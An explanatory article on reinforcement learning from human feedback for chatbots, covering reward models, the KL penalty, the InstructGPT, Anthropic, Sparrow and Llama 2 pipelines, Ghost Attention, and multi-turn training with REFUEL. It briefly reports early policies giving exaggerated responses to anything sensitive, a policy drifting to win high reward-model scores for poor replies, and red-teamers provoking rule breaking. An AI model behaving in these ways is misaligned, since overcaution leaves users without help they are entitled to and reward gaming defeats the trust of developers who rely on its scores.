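# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for dialogue: what it does for long conversations and what it costs

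## How human feedback trains a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a rule, such as a good reply in a conversation. Chatbot developers adopted it widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It is now one part of post-training, which is all the training that follows a model's first and usually largest round of learning from text.

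### From predicting text to answering

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To write, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict huge quantities of web text. The resulting base model continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to discuss executive orders, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that has had full post-training, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

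The model receives a conversation as one long text. Software called a chat template puts markers around each message to show whether it came from the developer, the user or the assistant, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's next message. The model therefore receives the earlier turns again each time it replies, as long as they fit within the length of text it can take in.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the base model to reply. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from example conversations. Developers usually count prediction errors only on the assistant's words, so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. In a conversation with several turns, they can count errors on every assistant message or only the last. Each example shows one acceptable reply but doesn't show which other replies would be worse. Preference training adds that information,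 and it judges each reply as a whole, whereas SFT works token by token.

### Comparing replies and scoring them

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that most later recipes are based on. OpenAI first trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on roughly 13,000 prompts. About 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, with the better reply in each pair labelled, so four replies give six pairs and nine give 36.

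The labels are noisy. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They had not written most of the prompts they judged, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that they may have misunderstood what the prompt writers meant. This matters for dialogue because a chatbot in a live conversation could ask the user what they meant.

The next step fits a reward model. Developers take the SFT model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

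P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If reply A scores 1.2 and reply B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73. It therefore predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

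Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the reply people chose. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a wrong prediction changes the scores more than a right one.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would fit the data just as well, as would adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore means only that the reply should be preferred to a lower-scoring reply to the same prompt, not that it is good. The formula also gives each reply a single score for all raters. If half the raters like brief answers and half like long ones, the best it can do is score the two alike. In practice, the scores carry over fairly well from one group of raters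 to another. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on choices made by four-fifths of their contractors, the models predicted 72.4% of those contractors' choices and 69.6% of the others'.

### Training the policy against the score

The chatbot in training is the policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. Training takes a prompt, has the policy write a reply, scores the reply with the reward model and changes the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The standard objective is to maximise

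E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt (in a chat, the conversation so far), y is a reply drawn from the policy π, and E is the average over prompts and replies. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model that training started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. A reply that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was at the start loses about 2.3β from its score, because the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3.

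Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy that moves far from such text can get high scores for poor replies. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer, to a degree that depends on β. The ideal policy under this objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the two replies from before, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, start out equally likely, then with β at 1 the ideal policy favours A over B by 73 to 27, the same split as among the raters. With β at 0.1, it favours A by about 22,000 to one, so a mild majority preference can turn into near-uniform behaviour.

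Three abbreviations for training methods come up constantly:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, raises the probability of replies that score better than expected and, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, clips its objective so that there is nothing to gain from an overly large change in one update.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model and trains directly on preference pairs, making the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely relative to the reference model.
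- RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a name from *Tulu 3* (2024), keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, which pays a fixed reward for, say, a correct answer in mathematics and nothing otherwise.

Current recipes combine these methods. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 recipe used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and only about ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. Since then, developers have shifted computing effort towards reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and several now train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one. They still use human preferences because nobody has an automatic check for whether an explanation suited the person who asked for it.

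### Where the method came from

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to dialogue well before large language models. Chatbots of the time often fell back on "I don't know" or got stuck in loops because they were trained only to predict the next line. To fix this, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had two simulated speakers talk to each other for up to five turns and rewarded each utterance using a hand-written formula. The formula gave half the weight to coherence, a quarter to adding something new and a quarter to being easy to answer. Human judges only slightly preferred the resulting model to an earlier one when they saw single replies (40% to 36%, with the rest ties), but they preferred it by 72% to 12% when they saw whole five-turn conversations. The formula was the method's weak point, and Li and colleagues wrote that ideally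 the system would receive real rewards from humans.

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to learn a reward from a small amount of human feedback, though for Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, and the system needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. OpenAI and others then applied the idea to text, at first mainly for summaries. InstructGPT followed in early 2022, and contractors preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. In its announcement of ChatGPT later that year, which Lambert quotes, OpenAI said it had used the same methods with slight differences in data collection. InstructGPT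 learned from human judgements of one reply at a time, unlike the 2016 system, which was trained to pursue reward over whole conversations but without any human judgement.

### One reply or a whole conversation

Theorists call training on one reply at a time a contextual bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The learner sees a context, makes one choice and receives a reward, which ends the round. Ouyang and colleagues use the term for their own set-up, in which the model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response and the episode ends. A long chat can still be used in this training, with its earlier turns included in the prompt as fixed text, but the episode ends before the user's next message.

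In a real conversation, the user's next message depends on the chatbot's reply. The standard model of this is a Markov decision process. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the chatbot's reply. Together they determine the probabilities of the user's possible answers, and the longer conversation becomes the new state. The process runs for H steps, where H is called the horizon, and the aim is a good result over the whole conversation. A contextual bandit is the special case in which H equals 1. The reward may come at every turn or once at the end. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, gives a general formula that adds up a value for every turn. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses a single reward at the end, based on a judge's comparison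 of two finished conversations.

Whether a reply looks good can depend on whether it is judged alone or as part of the whole conversation. Lang and colleagues observe that a seller who opens with a very high price can seem to have made a mistake, even when the opening is part of a strategy that leads to a better sale. They also note that answering a question directly is normally right, but a chatbot that lacks the necessary information may do better to ask for it. A rater who sees only the two candidate replies can hardly tell whether asking is better, because the value of asking depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it.

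Adding up the single-reply scores over a conversation does not solve the problem, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores for replies to the same prompt. The reward model can therefore add any constant to all the scores for a prompt and still fit the comparisons equally well. This constant cancels out within one turn but not across turns, because the chatbot's earlier replies influence which prompts come later. The total then depends on constants that human judgements did not determine. Scoring a whole conversation requires evidence about whole conversations, which costs more to gather and requires a person or a program to play the user. The training algorithm must also turn one verdict at the end into credit or blame for each of many replies. Algorithms that do this exist, but they are much newer than the pipeline described above.

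Testing has the same division. In their survey, Li and colleagues call a test static if it grades the model's next message after a fixed transcript, and interactive if the conversation continues from what the model writes. Only an interactive test can show whether a clarifying question brought out the missing fact.

### Three senses of holding up

"Robust over many turns" can refer to three different abilities, and training that strengthens one may leave another untouched or weaken it.

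Keeping track of a conversation means using information from earlier turns and recovering from wrong assumptions. A user who mentions a nut allergy in the first message and asks for a dessert in the tenth should get a recipe without nuts. If the chatbot took "bank" to mean a riverbank and the user next mentions an overdraft, it should drop that assumption and any conclusions based on it.

Keeping to the rules means following instructions and safety limits as strictly late in a chat as at the start. A chatbot can fail at this even if it remembers every detail of the conversation. If a developer tells it to answer only in French, it should still do so in turn 40. It should also still refuse to help with a weapon, even when the user approaches the subject in small, innocent-looking steps.

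Standing firm means not giving in to pressure from a user. If a user disputes a correct answer three times without giving a reason, the chatbot should keep its answer, even if agreeing would be more pleasant.

A chatbot should change its answer when a user's objection supplies a fact it lacked, but not when the user merely insists. The two cases can look much alike, since either may begin with "No, that's wrong." Training that rewards every change of answer after an objection will make the chatbot better at correcting its mistakes but also more likely to abandon correct answers. A test made up only of mistaken objections will give the highest score to a chatbot that never changes its answer.

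## Standard RLHF on dialogue: the steps and the measured gains

A team that applies RLHF to dialogue repeats the steps of the method in a loop, collecting new judgements on the replies of each improved policy. Three papers document this loop in detail. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant from Anthropic. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot for factual questions that can search the web. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's Llama 2-Chat. The results are historical, since these models are far weaker than current chatbots, but teams still face the same choices.

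| | Anthropic | DeepMind (Sparrow) | Meta (Llama 2-Chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 52 billion parameters | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| Raters chose between | two replies at each turn | several possible next messages, for either speaker | two replies |
| Scores | one, for helpfulness and harmlessness together | a preference score, plus the probability of breaking each of 23 rules | one for helpfulness, one for safety |
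| Optimiser | PPO | advantage actor-critic, a relative of PPO | fine-tuning on the best of several samples, later PPO as well |
| New data | roughly weekly, for about five weeks | repeated rounds | 14 weekly batches |

### Gathering conversations and choices

Anthropic collected conversations and judgements in the same session. A crowdworker typed a message, chose between two possible replies, and continued the conversation from the chosen one. A typical chat had about four of these rounds. The workers had written the requests themselves, so they knew what they wanted, unlike most of InstructGPT's contractors. But they compared the replies before seeing where either would lead, which hides the value of a clarifying question, and nobody continued the conversation from the rejected reply.

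DeepMind had a model write candidate messages for both speakers, and raters picked the best continuation each time. This produces long dialogues with little typing, but the user messages don't come from real users. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts and chose between replies from two versions of the model, sampled with different amounts of randomness to make the replies differ more. Meta deliberately collected more multi-turn examples as the project went on, and the dialogues in its 1.4 million comparisons average 3.9 turns.

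Crowdworkers judge replies quickly and bring a wide range of requests, while experts catch errors that a casual reader misses. Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers and selected them for the quality of their writing, expecting that people who held interesting conversations would also judge replies well. Early on, about 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. When Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the pairs of replies, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. The researchers had told workers that lying is not helpful, yet workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did, which suggests that training averages out some individual mistakes, but it cannot average out mistakes that most raters share, such as trusting a link without clicking it.

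Narrower questions make raters more consistent. In Sparrow's second rating task, a participant received one rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to lead the chatbot into breaking it, and then reported whether it had. Glaese and colleagues tested this approach on 1,078 dialogues. Participants targeted a specific rule in about half of them and a general rule against harmful statements in the rest. Other raters then judged the dialogues against every rule. Their agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The general rule was still useful for finding gaps, because at least 19 of the dialogues that targeted it contained harms that no specific rule covered. Unlike the preference judgements, these rule judgements applied to the whole conversation.

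The rule for collecting Anthropic's harmlessness data distorted the later turns of conversations. Workers trying to provoke bad behaviour chose the more harmful reply each time, to explore how far the model would go. The conversations therefore got worse as they went on, and beyond the first turn the data had few examples of skilful answers to harmful requests. Early policies trained on this data gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and advised others to have workers pick the best reply rather than the more harmful one.

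### Turning choices into scores

In Anthropic's tests, the reward model predicted workers' choices somewhat better on the first exchange than on later ones, and about equally well on all later ones. This is encouraging for scoring replies late in a chat, but the tests only covered which of two next replies a worker picked, not whether the conversation went well.

Meta's final models had modest overall accuracy, correctly predicting 63.2% of people's choices about helpfulness and 64.5% about safety. The errors were mostly in cases where people barely had a preference. When annotators marked one reply "significantly better", accuracy was 80.7% for helpfulness and 94.3% for safety, but on near-ties it was about 55% for both.

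Teams can use the strength of a preference or throw it away. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. Meta changed the reward model's loss so that clear preferences had to produce large differences in score:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) − m))))

Here A is the reply the annotator chose, and m is a margin that depends on how strongly the annotator preferred it. In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near-tie. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the loss is 0.31 with no margin but 2.13 with a margin of 3, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The margin improved accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% on average.

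Helpfulness and harmlessness are conflicting goals. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on only one kind of data, its accuracy on the other was far below chance. Training on a mixture of both fixed this, and larger models performed better with any given mixture, which supports using a single score. Meta expected one model to have difficulty with both goals, so it trained a separate model for each. It used the safety score if the prompt might draw an unsafe reply or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. At that threshold, 89% of the replies the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of all unsafe replies.

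Sparrow's rule model received the text of a rule along with a dialogue and estimated the probability that the chatbot had broken the rule. Given one dialogue in which the chatbot broke a rule and one in which it didn't, the model rated the first as worse 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general safety classifier trained on the same dialogues. For reinforcement learning, DeepMind averaged the rule scores, rescaled the result and added it to the preference score. In a plain average over 23 rules, a breach the model is certain of changes the result by only about 4%, so good scores on the other 22 can nearly hide it. Meta's switch avoids this problem but depends heavily on where the team sets the threshold.

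When DeepMind trained the chatbot on the preference score alone, raters liked its replies much better, but it broke more rules. DeepMind got the lowest violation rate by adding the rule score and conversations in which people or another model had tried to provoke violations. Raters still clearly preferred this version to the untrained model.

### Optimising, then collecting again

Anthropic's PPO training scored one reply at a time, as InstructGPT's did. Crowdworkers supplied 137,000 of the prompts, and a language model wrote another 369,000. The KL penalty was so small that Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

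Sparrow's training added self-play, in which the policy wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. After each message was scored, the program could add it to the dialogue as context for a later round, and dialogues could grow to 12 messages. The policy thus practised replying to conversations it had shaped, including its own earlier mistakes. But each message earned only its own score, so a good question in message 3 got no credit for an excellent answer it led to in message 5.

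Meta began with a simpler method, rejection sampling. The team generated several replies to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned the model on it as if a person had written it. At first, each version was trained only on samples from the version before. The third version was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier ones, so the team began including the best samples from all earlier versions. The team added PPO only in the last stage.

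All the teams repeated the cycle, because a reward model learns from the replies of one policy and then has to score those of a better one. Touvron and colleagues warn that its accuracy can quickly degrade unless it trains on samples from the latest model. Bai and colleagues tested the benefit of fresh data by training two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all came from their initial model. For the second, a third came from recent RLHF policies and a third from samples that a reward model had selected. With the amount of data and all other settings equal, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on fresher data.

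Repeated collection costs more than a single round, and each round tends to be harder than the last. The reward model's accuracy was 74% on pairs from Anthropic's initial model but 67% on pairs from the RLHF policies. At Meta, the share of pairs that raters judged nearly equal grew as the replies improved. RLHF also makes a policy's replies more alike, which gives raters less to choose between, so Anthropic had them work with several versions of the policy at once.

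### Ghost Attention

Even with a large supply of multi-turn comparisons, Meta's early RLHF models lost track of standing instructions. A user might open with "Act as Napoleon", and a few turns later the chatbot would be speaking as itself again. Meta's remedy, which it called Ghost Attention, builds training examples in which an instruction from the start of the conversation still governs a much later reply:

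1. Take a conversation with several turns and attach the instruction to every user message.
2. Have the latest RLHF model reply. It follows the instruction easily because the reminder is right there.
3. Delete the instruction from every user message except the first.
4. Fine-tune the model to produce the same reply without the reminders, counting errors only on the final reply.

Step 4 leaves out the earlier assistant messages because they may not follow the instruction, and the model should not learn to imitate them. The team made up instructions by combining hobbies, languages and public figures, and shortened half of them so the model would also learn to follow short ones.

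To test memory, Meta gave the chatbot a persona or hobby in the first message and later asked questions such as "What is your favorite hobby?" Without Ghost Attention, the model answered correctly every time at turn 2, 10% of the time at turn 4 and never at turn 6. With it, the model answered correctly every time up to turn 20, where the test ended. Touvron and colleagues also show the model following kinds of instructions that were not in the training data, such as always answering with a haiku.

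This is the largest multi-turn improvement in any of the three projects, and it came from supervised fine-tuning on specially built conversations. Preference training had not fixed the failure, even though annotators had compared replies inside conversations of about four turns. But the test was narrow, since recalling a hobby when asked about it is easier than applying an unmentioned constraint to a new task.

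### Gains over several turns

In Anthropic's main comparison, a crowdworker chatted live with two models at once. Both models offered a reply at every turn, and the reply the worker chose became part of the history. Workers preferred the RLHF models to versions that Anthropic had trained to behave as if they had been given a helpful prompt. They also preferred the policies with weekly updates to those without. This format is limited for judging long conversations because neither model held a whole one. Each continued from a history that the other had partly written, so the other model's replies could help it recover from an early mistake. In a separate comparison with conversations by professional writers, crowdworkers chose the model's replies about 57% of the time, a result that Bai and colleagues ask readers to treat with caution.

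Sparrow's tests give better evidence of what caused the gains, because DeepMind compared RLHF with SFT as well as with a prompted model. The final system also sampled eight replies and showed the user the one with the highest combined score. When it cited evidence in multi-turn dialogues, raters found its answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. With the same selection among eight replies, the SFT model reached 76% and the prompted model 71%. The two-point lead over SFT is within the margin of error, so most of the measured gain came from selecting among several replies and fine-tuning on good dialogues.

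When participants tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations, well below the rate for the prompted models. But Sparrow did no better than those models on the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. The team had collected less data on these rules, partly to spare its raters, and web searches often turned up support for bad answers. Rules about single statements also did not reduce bias that shows only across many statements. On one test of gender stereotypes, where 0 is balanced and 1 is always stereotyped, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after RLHF.

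DeepMind also asked participants to judge whole conversations. After chatting freely about factual questions, they rated Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy 69% of the time, compared with 54% for a prompted model without web search. Sparrow used web search, RLHF and selection among eight replies, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

Meta ran the biggest human evaluation, with about 4,000 prompts and three raters for each comparison. Against the ChatGPT of March 2023, Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the time and tied 31.5%, and its win rate showed no trend with the number of turns. But the longer prompts were fixed transcripts that annotators had produced by chatting with one or both models, and raters judged only the last reply. All the human comparisons were with other developers' chatbots, which differed from Llama 2-Chat in size, data and training. Meta did track its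 own progress from SFT through five versions of RLHF, using its reward models and GPT-4 as judges, and both showed improvement.

### Unfamiliar requests and variety

Conversations drift into subjects that the training data doesn't cover, so it matters whether RLHF helps on unfamiliar input. The most careful evidence comes from single prompts. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from Meta: SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16, which draws 16 answers from the SFT model and returns the one with the highest reward score. Best-of-16 uses a reward model without reinforcement learning, so it helps separate the effects of the two.

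The comparison covered two tasks, summarising and following instructions. Models trained to summarise Reddit posts were tested on news articles. Models trained to follow instructions were tested on AlpacaEval, a mixed set of instructions from other sources, and on a harder set in which a single message contained several steps that often built on each other. GPT-4 compared every answer with a reference answer.

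On summaries, best-of-16 did best and SFT did worst on both Reddit posts and news. All the methods did worse on news than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts. On instructions, RLHF did best on every test set. Performance dropped about equally for each method on AlpacaEval, but on the multi-step set it dropped much less for RLHF than for SFT. When answers were compared directly, RLHF's win rate over SFT also rose by about 3.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval.

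The claim that RLHF generalises better than SFT can therefore mean either that it scores higher on unfamiliar input or that its score drops less when the input becomes unfamiliar. RLHF scored higher on unfamiliar input in every test, but its drop was clearly smaller only on the multi-step instructions. On milder changes, the drop was similar or slightly larger. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the multi-step result may explain why RLHF models do so well with real users, whose requests often differ greatly from the training data. In the multi-step prompts, later steps depend on earlier ones, as in a conversation, but they all arrive in a single message, so the model never has to build on a reply the user has already seen.

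*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on generalisation error that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves the bound. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the data covers those features well. It does not show that RLHF outperforms SFT.

The cost was variety. To measure it, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and computed two quantities for each model:

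- variety per input: the average, over all posts, of how much the 16 summaries of one post differ
- variety across inputs: how much the first summaries of all 500 posts differ from one another

They measured how much outputs differed in wording, meaning and logic, the last based on how often sentences contradict or imply each other. For a single input, the RLHF model's outputs were far less varied than the SFT model's in wording and meaning, and about as varied in logic. The loss of variety across inputs was smaller, but the RLHF model still wrote somewhat alike about different posts. Best-of-16 was at least about as varied as SFT across inputs, which suggests that the optimisation, not the reward model, caused the loss. A stronger KL penalty reduced quality, as expected, but it also reduced per-input variety.

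These results cover summaries only. In early experiments with instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference, possibly because the measures suit short texts. Meta found that with more RLHF, Llama 2-Chat's answers to a repeated factual question became more alike, while its answers to creative prompts stayed varied. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a controlled study from the research group EleutherAI, found that SFT and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether it is measured in single-token probabilities or in the finished text.

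### AI labels, rubrics and automatic checks

Developers have since handed part of the raters' work to models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human choices for helpfulness but used a model's judgements for harmlessness. The model first criticised and revised its own replies, and the revised replies became examples for fine-tuning. It then compared pairs of replies in place of a person. AI labels are cheap, and they spare people from reading disturbing text, a concern that was one reason Sparrow had too little data on its most sensitive rules. But a policy trained on AI labels inherits the labelling model's errors. When Meta asked GPT-4 in 2023 to pick the better of two replies, it matched annotators' choices about helpfulness 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a reward model Meta had trained for this. Much stronger models now do this work, so the size of that gap is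 out of date.

Written rubrics extend Sparrow's approach to individual requests. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain or avoid, a grader model marks each item, and the training program turns the marks into a reward. If a user asks for a week of vegetarian dinners within a budget, the items might be that the plan covers seven days, includes only vegetarian dishes and stays within budget. Specific items should make grading more consistent, as they did for Sparrow's raters. Weighting is still a problem, as it was for Sparrow, because a plan with one chicken dish that is otherwise correct may still score well.

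Rubrics can also be used alongside RLVR's automatic checks. In a conversation about code, an automatic check can test whether the final program runs, and a rubric can assess whether it follows a constraint from the second message. Current training recipes, such as Tülu 3's, usually combine SFT, preference training and RLVR, so a current chatbot's skill in long conversations is poor evidence that any one of these methods works.

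### RLHF, scale or better data

The gains of 2022 did not come from scale alone. Anthropic trained models of seven sizes, and crowdworkers' ratings rose with size at roughly the same rate for the RLHF versions as for the versions trained to imitate a helpful prompt. At a given size, RLHF added an improvement that would otherwise have required a larger model. This is fairly strong evidence that RLHF improved the next reply in conversations of around four turns.

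The evidence for ruling out better data as the cause of the gains is weaker. Bai and colleagues had no SFT stage, so their comparison does not show what workers could have achieved by spending the same effort writing good replies instead of choosing between them. DeepMind did include an SFT model, which nearly matched RLHF on the quality of cited answers. Anthropic's equal-sized datasets show that the source of the comparisons matters even when the training method stays the same. Touvron and colleagues credit RLHF with much of Llama 2-Chat's quality, arguing that people can recognise a better answer than they could write. This is plausible, and their SFT model's answers were already often competitive with those written by human annotators, but Meta did not test spending the same budget on further SFT. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) found no comprehensive comparison of how RLHF and SFT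 models change with scale.

These projects offer almost no evidence in favour of standard RLHF for conversations much longer than four turns, and the use of Ghost Attention is evidence that standard RLHF alone was not enough. A fair test would start from one base model, spend the same amount on SFT and on RLHF, let each chatbot hold its own conversations, and have users judge the outcome. Touvron and colleagues proposed the last part of this test as an improvement on their own evaluation, suggesting that the models be given a task to complete and rated on the overall experience over multiple turns.

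## Training on whole conversations instead of single replies

A model trained on single replies to recorded chats learns from histories it did not write, and its reward does not depend on what happens after its reply. Newer algorithms correct one or both of these faults. In most of them, the model holds whole conversations itself, and the reward for each reply depends on how the conversation ends.

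### Histories the model did not write

In a live chat, a chatbot's fifth reply follows four of its own. If it made a wrong assumption in its second reply, or writes longer replies than the model that produced the training data, the conversation no longer resembles anything it trained on. Good results on recorded conversations are therefore weak evidence that it will do well in live ones. Statisticians call this mismatch between training inputs and real inputs covariate shift. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regressing the Relative Future* that covariate shift explains much of the weakness of single-turn methods in long conversations.

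The same problem is well known in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a human driver. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back from the edge. The program drifts a little, encounters a view it was never trained on, steers worse and drifts further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell analysed the problem formally in 2011. They proposed letting the learner drive and having the expert show what to do in the situations it got into.

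Small errors add up in the same way in a chat. If each reply has a 5% chance of taking the conversation somewhere training did not cover, and the chatbot never recovers, 19% of conversations will be off course by turn 5, after four replies. By turn 20, 62% will be off course.

For a chatbot, letting the learner drive means using on-policy data, which are conversations the current model produced. Gao and colleagues link covariate shift to models' known failures to ask for missing information and to correct their own mistakes. The link is clearest for mistakes, because a model can't practise recovering from errors that never appear in its training histories. For clarifying questions, the scoring seems at least as important as the histories. Sparrow's self-play corrected the histories but still scored each message separately.

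### REFUEL: playing two replies to the end

REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, deals with both faults. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user, played by another language model, until the conversation ends.
2. The program picks a turn at random, returns to that point and has the model write a different reply.
3. The model and the simulated user continue from the new reply to the end.
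4. A reward model scores both finished conversations.
5. Training changes the probabilities of the two replies to reflect the difference between the final scores.

A program can easily return to an earlier point in a text conversation by feeding the model only the text up to that point. A human user would remember how the conversation first ended, which is one reason to use a simulated user.

The mathematics extends the single-reply objective. Let s be the conversation so far, y a reply and π_t the current policy. Q(s, y) is the average final score if the model gives reply y and then carries on as π_t would. Each round looks for the policy π that maximises

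E[Q(s, y)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

Here Q takes the place of the score for a single reply. The penalty now measures how far the policy has moved since the last round, not since the start of training, and η controls the size of the step. The solution has the same form as in single-reply training:

π_new(y|s) = π_t(y|s) · exp(η · Q(s, y)) / Z(s)

Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Calculating it would require adding up a term for every possible reply, so REFUEL gets rid of it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

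Q(s, y) = (1/η) · [ln Z(s) + ln(π_new(y|s) / π_t(y|s))]

The same equation holds for the other reply, y′, with the same Z(s), because both replies start from the same point. Subtracting one equation from the other removes Z(s):

Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′) = (1/η) · [ln(π_new(y|s) / π_t(y|s)) − ln(π_new(y′|s) / π_t(y′|s))]

The true values of Q are unknown, but the final score of one played-out conversation is an unbiased estimate. REFUEL therefore replaces the left-hand side with the difference between the two final scores, R − R′, and minimises the squared error:

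loss = {(1/η) · [ln(π(y|s) / π_t(y|s)) − ln(π(y′|s) / π_t(y′|s))] − (R − R′)}²

Suppose a request is ambiguous. Reply y asks what the user meant, and reply y′ guesses. In one pair of conversations, the question leads to a final score of 0.9 and the guess to 0.4, so the target is the difference, 0.5. In another pair, the guess happens to be right, the scores are 0.8 and 0.9, and the target is −0.1. A least-squares fit gives the average, 0.2. With η at 1, the new policy multiplies the odds of asking relative to guessing by e^0.2 ≈ 1.22.

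Gao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the best policy from the training rounds can fall short of a comparison policy. The limit shrinks with more rounds and a smaller fitting error, and grows with longer conversations. It applies only to comparison policies whose conversations the model in training would also produce from time to time, because REFUEL does not search for new strategies. If the model almost never asks clarifying questions, for example, REFUEL has almost no examples of them to learn from.

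### Win rates by turn

Gao and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B, with the larger Llama-3.1-70B as the simulated user. They then had each model hold 500 five-turn test conversations. GPT-4 compared these with conversations by Llama-3-8B before this training, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

The most useful comparison is with REBEL, a single-turn method that fits score differences in the same way. Gao and colleagues varied whether the conversation histories were recorded or came from the current model, and whether the score covered only the last reply or the rest of the conversation.

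| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, recorded histories, last reply only | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL, own histories, last reply only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, recorded histories, played to the end | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL (own histories, played to the end), first iteration | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
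| REFUEL, second iteration | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no extra training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

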